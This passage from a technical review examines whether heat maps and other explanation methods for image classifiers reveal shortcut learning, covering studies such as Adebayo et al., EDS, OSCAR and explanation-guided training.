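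A simplified version of the data shows why this happens. Suppose an image has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and all the others are 0. The rule "add up the first five numbers and check the sign" is always right, and its gradient is 1 for each of the five, including the four that are 0 in a given image. A linear rule has the same gradient for every image, so its gradient can't single out the number that matters in each one. A network with a hidden layer could in principle do this. But Shah and colleagues prove that, for such data, a very wide network has a maximum-margin solution whose gradient is equally large at all five positions. The networks they trained on such data behaved the same way.

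In this example, the gradient correctly shows that the output would change if one of the zeros became a little larger, but not what determined the answer for this image. Heat on the square may only mean that a digit there would have mattered, though a reader would naturally think that the network had used the square.

However, the experiment doesn't fully establish that the network ignored the square. The researchers report whether the answers changed, but not how far the logits moved. They also found that five other mapping methods marked the square. One of these was occlusion, which suggests that covering part of the square did move the logit. This may be because the network used the square to work out which block held the digit, or because half-covered squares were unfamiliar.

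Adversarial training did not stop networks from ignoring the photograph beside a digit, but it did produce much better heat maps. The gradients of networks trained this way marked only the digit.

The same paper gives less direct evidence from photographs. The researchers ranked the pixels of each image by the size of their gradient, kept only the highest or only the lowest, and trained new networks on what was left. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, networks trained on the lowest-ranked pixels were more accurate than those trained on the highest-ranked ones when fewer than about 40% of the pixels remained. The researchers acknowledge that the main limitation of this comparison is its assumption that the new networks rely on the same features as the old ones.

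### Heat that comes from a fixed rule

Some network designs produce maps that favour the object whatever the network has learned. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, preprint, November 2026) describes networks in which each layer has an extra rule that training can't change. The rule strengthens or weakens each unit according to the activity around the same position in the layer's input. Cohen and Gilmore adapted it from Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on.

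They trained five networks of each type on handwritten digits and compared the average gradient per pixel on the digit and on the background. In a separate test, they replaced digit pixels with random noise, then did the same to an equal number of background pixels.

| Network | Gradient on the digit relative to the background | Accuracy without noise | Noise on the digit | Noise on the background |
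|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, with the rule | 5 times | 96.5% | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| Fully connected, without it | 2 times | 98.4% | 94.4% | 96.9% |
| Convolutional, with the rule | 13 times | 98.8% | 60.5% | 96.3% |
| Convolutional, without it | 3 times | 99.0% | 74.4% | 67.0% |

The gradient maps of all four types marked the digit more strongly than the background in every one of the 1,000 test images. But for the fully connected network with the rule, noise on the background hurt performance more than noise on the digit. The ordinary convolutional network shows the same mismatch.

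Cohen and Gilmore found the cause of the first mismatch. A gradient can travel back to the image through the trained weights or through the fixed rule, and they blocked the route through the rule. In the fully connected network, the gradient fell from about $4 \times 10^{-2}$ per pixel to $4 \times 10^{-13}$, so nearly all of it had come through the rule. The network's heat map therefore showed where the rule is most sensitive, which is near the strokes of the digit. When they blocked the same route in the convolutional network with the rule, its gradients favoured the digit slightly more than before.

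In another of their checks, the gradient of the ordinary convolutional network was about 12 times as large on the digit as on the background before any training. Training reduced this ratio to 3. A map can therefore mark the object clearly when the network has learned nothing about it, so heat on the object is not necessarily a good sign.

The noise test is weaker evidence than the blocked gradient. Random noise is grey on average, so a digit made of noise still stands out against a black background, and a network can probably recognise much of its outline. Noise on the background adds bright specks that were not in the training images. The two changes alter the same number of pixels but remove different amounts of information, so the difference between 79.8% and 85.3% does not reliably measure how much the network relies on each region. The convolutional network with the rule is a clearer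 case, because its accuracy fell by 38 points with noise on the digit and by less than 3 with noise on the background.

### A location in the network is not a location in the image

Class-activation methods treat each cell in a deep layer as representing the part of the image at the same position. HiResCAM can therefore correctly identify the cells the network uses and still mark the wrong object, if those cells carry information from other parts of the image.

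In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured how much information from one part of an object ends up at another. They used vision transformers trained by other groups, and images of faces and birds with labels describing particular parts, such as the colour of a wing. They ran each whole image through a transformer, averaged the features at the position of one part, and trained a linear classifier to predict the labels from that average.

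They then compared how well features at the right part and at the wrong parts predict a label, for example by predicting the colour of the wing from the features at the head. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the labels. If each location carried only its own information, features at the right part should predict much better, unless the parts are correlated (a bird with a black head often has black wings too).

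To allow for such correlations, they repeated the test with the parts isolated from the start. The transformer processed each part without any information from the others, so the wrong part could help only through real correlations. This table shows the advantage of the right part over the wrong ones, in percentage points:

| Transformer | Faces, whole image processed | Faces, parts isolated | Birds, whole image processed | Birds, parts isolated |
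|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 3.6 | 26.6 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| DINOv2 | 1.8 | 26.5 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| MAE | 6.1 | 24.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

In the faces, the right part had almost no advantage when the transformer processed the whole image, so information had spread widely between the parts. The effect was much smaller in the birds, probably because their parts are more strongly correlated to begin with. For MAE, the effect was less than one point.

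The researchers also tested chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the signs of disease. They divided each X-ray into regions and checked whether the region with the highest score for a disease overlapped the outline at all. With RAD-DINO, a transformer trained on chest X-rays, it did in 53% of cases when the network processed the whole image and 62% when it processed the regions separately. Processing them separately raised the rate from 40% to 90% for collapsed lungs but lowered it from 43% to 36% for lung lesions. A network that processes the regions separately and learns where to draw them reached 76%, with roughly twice the computation.

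Like the probes that Kirichenko and colleagues trained, these tests show where information is available, not whether a classifier uses it. Aniraj and colleagues tested transformers, whereas Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks. But convolutional networks also mix information from different locations. In VGG16, Grad-CAM draws each cell of the feature map as a patch about 16 pixels wide, but the cell can depend on an area of the image about 150 times as large.

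Because of this mixing, a heat map could highlight the object at the centre of an image when the network relies on a mark at the edge. If a cell near the centre carries the information about that mark to the output, a map that correctly highlights the cell will also highlight the central object.

### Changing the marked region

A reader can check for all of these errors by changing the marked region of the image and measuring how much the logit changes. The change has to be made in the image rather than in the feature maps, because deleting the central cell of the feature maps in the last example would change the output and seem to confirm the heat map.

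In the modified VGG16, replacing the lower animal with anything would leave the logit unchanged, so the result would be easy to interpret. In other networks, the logit can change either because the network uses the replaced object or because the altered image is unlike the training images. The replacement should therefore be something that could have appeared in the training images, such as an object of another class in the same place. It also helps to alter an unmarked region of about the same size for comparison, since a logit change of 2 means little if the same kind of alteration elsewhere changes the logit by 3.

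If the logit doesn't change when a region is altered, the region may still matter because another cue provides the same information, so it is worth altering regions together as well as separately.

In the earlier example of a two-object network that relies slightly on the centre, replacing the central object in the class 0 image changes the output by 1.0, and replacing the edge object changes it by 6.0. These two numbers would be enough to reject a heat map of that network that put most of its heat on the centre.

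## Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

Replacing part of an image and measuring the logit is a good way to check a heat map, but someone has to decide which part to replace. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who has to approve a finished network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images. They asked whether explanations computed after training would alert her.

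### Networks that really use the tag

The researchers used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. The network sorts the hand X-rays into five age groups, from infancy to after puberty. In the training images of one class, the researchers added a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of stripes, or a blur over the background. They call the tag and the stripes visible and the blur non-visible.

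They then measured how much each network relied on the artefact. They took images that the network had not assigned to the artefact's class $j$, added the artefact, and recorded how often the answer changed to $j$:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{answer with artefact} = j \mid \text{answer without it} \neq j)$$

A network that scored above 0.85 counted as a shortcut network. A normal network had to score below 0.1 for every artefact and every class.

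Because this is a conflict test, the bones of the hand may still affect the logit even when the prediction follows the tag. The researchers' reference answer attributes the prediction entirely to the tag, so even a faithful map might not match it exactly.

They tested three kinds of explanation. The first was heat maps, which they made with plain gradients and three related methods: integrated gradients; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image; and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back to the image.

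The second was a concept method called TCAV. The user collects images that share a concept, such as the wrist or a hospital tag, and a linear classifier learns to separate the network's internal features for these images from those for other images. The classifier's weights define a direction, and TCAV measures how the logit changes when the features move in that direction. For the hands, a radiologist annotated images for six clinical concepts.

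The third kind of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a test image, which is how much the loss on the test image would change if a training image were given more weight in training. Estimates of this influence can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers computed them for a linear model that imitated the network.

### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the ranges over the four mapping methods for the hand X-rays:

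| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map of an image with the artefact, against a key that marks only the artefact | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Shortcut and normal networks' maps of images without the artefact | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Shortcut and normal networks' maps of images with the artefact | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The maps located the tag and the stripes fairly well, but not the blur. The size of this difference is uncertain because another table in the paper's appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison with the blur.

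The second row simulates an engineer who sees only images without the artefact. The researchers conclude that the maps would not reveal the shortcut to her. By their own scale, though, three of the four methods gave only weakly similar maps for the two kinds of network, with values of 0.35 to 0.39 for the tag. She couldn't use that difference, because she has only one network. The difference may also have little to do with the tag, because Apicella and colleagues found that maps often differ between networks that vary only in their random choices. Checking this would require comparing two normal networks, which the researchers did not do.

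This simulation also combines two problems, not knowing about the tag and having no images that contain it. If a hospital tags every X-ray of one class, the engineer's held-back images will have the tag too. A map of one of those images would probably mark the tag, so she would only have to notice it.

Even then, heat on the tag wouldn't prove that the network uses it. The maps of normal networks also resembled the key that marks only the tag, with a similarity above 0.4 for every method and dataset. For the dog photographs, the two kinds of network were almost indistinguishable:

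| Method | Network that uses the tag | Network that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With plain gradients, the explanations for the network that ignored the tag matched the key better than those for the network that used it. These false alarms are the same kind of error as highlighting the uninformative square in BlockMNIST.

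TCAV produced fewer false alarms. It distinguished shortcut networks from normal ones when the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, but not when they tested the blur. When they tested only the clinical concepts, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of network, though there may have been one. So TCAV can confirm that a network uses a tag only if someone thinks to test for tags.

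Ranking the training images had the same limitation. For a test image with a tag, a shortcut network's top-ranked training images included more tagged ones than a normal network's. But more of them also came from the test image's own class, probably because all the tagged training images belonged to one class. The share of top-ranked images from the same class is a common quality measure, and an engineer who relied on it would trust the faulty network more than the normal one.

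The ACE method is meant to work without named concepts, using segments cut from the images instead. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Two hundred readers

The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. These are the median ratings:

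| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had been warned and saw TCAV results rejected the shortcut network. Without a warning, no explanation brought the median rating below the midpoint of the scale.

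The explanations had some effect on people who had received no warning. Their median rating of the shortcut network was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with predictions alone, and the researchers mark all three results as statistically significant. The influential training images may have just made people more cautious in general, since the normal network also got 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, people rated the shortcut network one point below the normal one, which is a slight sign that they detected the problem. However, a rating of 3 would be unlikely to stop a hospital from using a network.

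About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model, but only a minority, 51 people, described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners. The study is therefore better evidence about general users than about experienced engineers.

### Information that readers cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable conclusion by replacing the human reader with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 normal ones. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to predict which kind had produced them. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would give 0.5.

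The images were simple computer-generated shapes from two collections, the flat dSprites and the three-dimensional 3dshapes. The artefacts were a small square at the top left, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. These are the ranges over the three artefacts:

| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
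| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even with heat maps of images that had no artefact and belonged to other classes. The researchers say these maps show no obvious sign that a person could use.

The two papers disagree mainly because they address different questions, and both can be right. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether an uninformed person would notice a problem, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the explanations contain any information about it. Unlike that person, the classifier had been trained on 140 labelled networks, half of which had the exact shortcut it was meant to detect. To build such a classifier, a developer would first have to think of the artefact. A fairer test of discovery would train the classifier on networks that use a square and test it on networks that use a stripe.

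Some of the information may not concern the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues constructed ideal heat maps for a toy task on dSprites, marking exactly what each kind of network should use. For images from other classes that lack the artefact, the ideal maps of both kinds of network mark the same thing, and the classifier scored 0.49. On real 3dshapes maps of such images, the score was at least 0.98, so the maps must have differed between the two kinds of network in some other way. The cause could be any systematic difference between the two sets of training runs.

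The measure matters too. Cardozo and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.996 between heat maps of pure noise, whereas Adebayo and colleagues found less than 0.00023 between two images of random noise. The standard SSIM formula can produce both results. For two unrelated noise images with the same average brightness and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, it is approximately

$$\text{SSIM} \approx \frac{C}{2\sigma^2 + C}$$

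where $C$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, usually 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. If $\sigma$ is 0.001, the result is 0.998, and if $\sigma$ is 1, it is 0.0004. A fixed scale of weak, moderate and high similarity therefore means little unless the maps have comparable contrast. The classifier's score is easier to interpret because it has a known value for guessing.

This criticism weakens the heat map results of Adebayo and colleagues but not their user study. The scores also depended on the dataset, since the same heat map method did much better on 3dshapes than on dSprites. Neither dataset resembles X-rays, so the high scores don't show how informative a heat map of an X-ray would be.

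### Newer methods

A developer may suspect that a network uses a patient's sex without knowing what in the image reveals it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called OSCAR for this situation. It compares the suspect network with a baseline that does the same task but learned from data in which sex and diagnosis are roughly unrelated, and with a network that predicts sex. OSCAR divides each heat map into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes each region's median rank over all the test images.

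If the suspect network and the sex predictor rank the regions similarly, they may be using the same evidence. But they may also agree simply because both look at the middle of the image, as the baseline does. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes the agreement that the baseline explains. With $r$ for ordinary correlations, and $t$, $s$ and $b$ for the suspect network, the sex predictor and the baseline, it is

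$$\rho = \frac{r_{ts} - r_{tb}\,r_{sb}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{tb}^2)(1-r_{sb}^2)}}$$

Suppose $r_{ts}$ is 0.8. If the baseline's correlations with the other two networks are 0.5 and 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.76. If they are 0.9 and 0.85, it is only 0.15, because the baseline explains most of the agreement.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on networks trained on data with a strong planted correlation. In one training set of 10,000 faces, all but 50 showed either a blond woman or a man with another hair colour. The partial correlations were between 0.85 and 0.97 for the faces, between 0.76 and 0.92 for chest X-rays, and 0.89 for brain scans. As the researchers added exceptions to the training data, they fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces.

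Reducing the influence of the regions OSCAR identified raised one face network's accuracy on its worst group from 20.8% to 74.8%. Using shuffled versions of OSCAR's map of those regions left it at about 21%. This is good evidence that the regions mattered for that network, although the researchers chose the strength of the adjustment using part of the balanced test set. For chest X-rays, one network improved from 25.9% to 30.3% and another got slightly worse.

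OSCAR requires sex labels, which a developer could use to simply compare accuracy between groups. In these experiments, that comparison already showed the problem, so OSCAR's main contribution is to locate it. The researchers also found that a probe could predict gender almost as well from the baseline face network's features as from the biased network's, which is another case of a network representing a cue without necessarily relying on it.

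OSCAR's heat maps mark regions of test images, so they can't show a cue that those images lack. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) look for the cue in the training images instead. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of training images of sheep and trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The test images had no square, and the network often misclassified sheep as cows. A Grad-CAM map of one misclassified image marked mainly the sheep, so it didn't reveal the cause.

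Their method first finds the training images that most affected the answer. For each training image, it calculates how the weights would have to change to reduce the loss, and compares this with the change that the test image calls for:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}},\ \nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}\big)$$

If $S$ is positive, a training step on one image would also reduce the loss on the other. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image gives a heat map. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square. When the researchers put the square on a larger share of the training images, the network relied on it more and the maps gave it more weight.

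The maps were tested on CIFAR-10 photographs by keeping only the highest-scored pixels of a training image and taking one more training step. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. This suggests the maps find pixels that matter for training, although the experiment had no planted shortcut.

A reader who knew nothing about the red square could notice it in such a map. But the researchers had planted it, and it is as conspicuous as a shortcut can be. A background blur would be a harder test. A useful control would be a network trained on images in which the square appeared equally often with sheep and cows, since heat on the square would then be a false alarm.

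*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) introduces a third method, which starts with a list of words for concepts, such as "smiling". For each concept, a model that matches images with text finds 50 suitable images and the patches where the concept appears. The method hides those patches and measures how much the probability of a class changes. It needs neither the network's weights nor its training data.

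The researchers compared the resulting ranking of concepts with a reference ranking obtained by blacking out outlined regions. For a ResNet-18 trained on faces, the rank correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.32 for TCAV. On a collection of everyday scenes, it was 0.32, compared with 0.17 for the best competing method. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison favours their method, because the reference ranking also comes from hiding regions. Both rankings share the weakness that hidden patches make an image unfamiliar.

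The final score can also rank a small but steady effect above a strong shortcut that the network uses only some of the time, because it divides the average effect by its standard deviation. Suppose hiding a tie changes the probability by 0.8 in half of the images and not at all in the rest. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.4, so the score is 1. If hiding a cup changes the probability by 0.04 in half of the images and 0.06 in the others, the score is 0.05/0.01 = 5.

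Testing a long list of concepts can still turn up something unexpected. Tokas and colleagues tested 79 objects on ten networks that write captions, and recorded the 20 objects in each network that most favoured words for men. Ties were in the top 20 in nine networks, which few people would find surprising, but toasters were there in eight. If the rankings were random and independent, one or two objects would reach the top 20 in at least six networks by chance, but it would be very unlikely for any object to do so in eight. This kind of testing can find an unsuspected shortcut only if it happens to be on the list, and the list can't include lighting, because lighting has no region to hide.

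### Training a network to produce the right map

If a map marks the wrong thing, one response is to train the network until the map marks the object. This is called explanation-guided learning. In its classic form, the training loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{map}}$$

The second part penalises a heat map that doesn't match an outline of the object, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters.

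Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether this changes what the network relies on. They placed small pictures of clothing on CIFAR-10 photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background that matched the clothing, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They used one test set with the same correlation and a shuffle test in which the shortcut matched the class only 10% of the time.

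Without guidance, a stronger correlation raised accuracy on the first test set and lowered it on the second, so the networks were using the shortcuts. The researchers then compared two approaches that need an outline of the clothing. One added a training penalty, either when the gradient map marked anything outside the clothing or when it differed from the outline. The other changed the training images, for instance by adding images of the clothing alone.

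| Approach | Largest average gain in accuracy | Effect on the map or on reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising the map | 1.6 points | Up to 14 points more of the map on the object |
| Changing the training images | 4.8 points | More reliance on the object |

The maps improved much more than the network's behaviour. Neither better maps nor better accuracy reliably made the explanations more faithful.

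A network could satisfy the penalty and keep the shortcut. Suppose the square contributes $9s^2 - 6s^3$ to the logit, where $s$ is the square's brightness, 0 when it is absent and 1 when it is present. The gradient is $18s(1-s)$, which is 0 in both cases, so a gradient map would not highlight the square. Yet adding the square raises the logit by 3. Dembinsky and colleagues did not show that their networks had learned such a function, but a penalty on the gradient alone does not rule it out.

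Showing the clothing alone worked best for the coloured square and for backgrounds that strongly matched the class, because it removes both. It was less effective for the colour cast, which also covers the clothing. The gains are probably somewhat overstated for all the approaches, because the researchers chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on the second test set. Accuracy on the first test set often fell, as expected when a network stops using a cue that still works there.

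The outlines show what the network should use, so this kind of training can reduce reliance on a background shortcut that nobody has identified. But after training with a penalty on the map, a map that marks the object is poor evidence that the shortcut is gone, because the network was trained to produce such a map.

### Confirming a suspicion or finding one

These methods differ in how much someone has to know before using them:

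| Method | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| Heat map of a test image | An image that contains the cue, and the class that the cue predicts |
| TCAV | A named concept and example images |
| Classifier trained on explanations | Many networks that have the same shortcut |
| OSCAR | Labels for a suspected attribute, balanced training data and aligned images |
| Training feature attribution | The training images, the network's weights and a test image to explain |
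| Hide and Seek | A list of concepts that each have a place in the image |

Most explanations help only someone who already suspects a shortcut. If the suspicion is specific, such as the hospital tag, a more direct test is to add the tag to other images and see whether the network's answers change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to decide which of their networks used the tag, then judged the explanations against the result. For confirming a shortcut that one can add or remove, a heat map is therefore less reliable than the test and saves hardly any work.

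Users don't have to name a cue before making heat maps of test or training images, so the maps can draw attention to one that nobody had thought of. Zech and colleagues noticed the metal token in the heat maps of their hospital network. The token was visible, confined to one spot and present in the images they inspected. A blur or a colour cast would be much easier to miss.

Finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a network has no shortcut. Suppose one network in five has a hidden shortcut, and an inspection of heat maps catches 30% of those but also raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. These rates are invented, since none of the studies measured them. After an inspection that finds nothing, the probability of a shortcut is

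$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.16$$

so it has fallen only from 20% to 16%. After an alarm it would be 43%, which is high enough to justify testing the marked object. As with the pneumonia network, a drop in accuracy at a new hospital can also raise the first suspicion, though it doesn't identify the cue.
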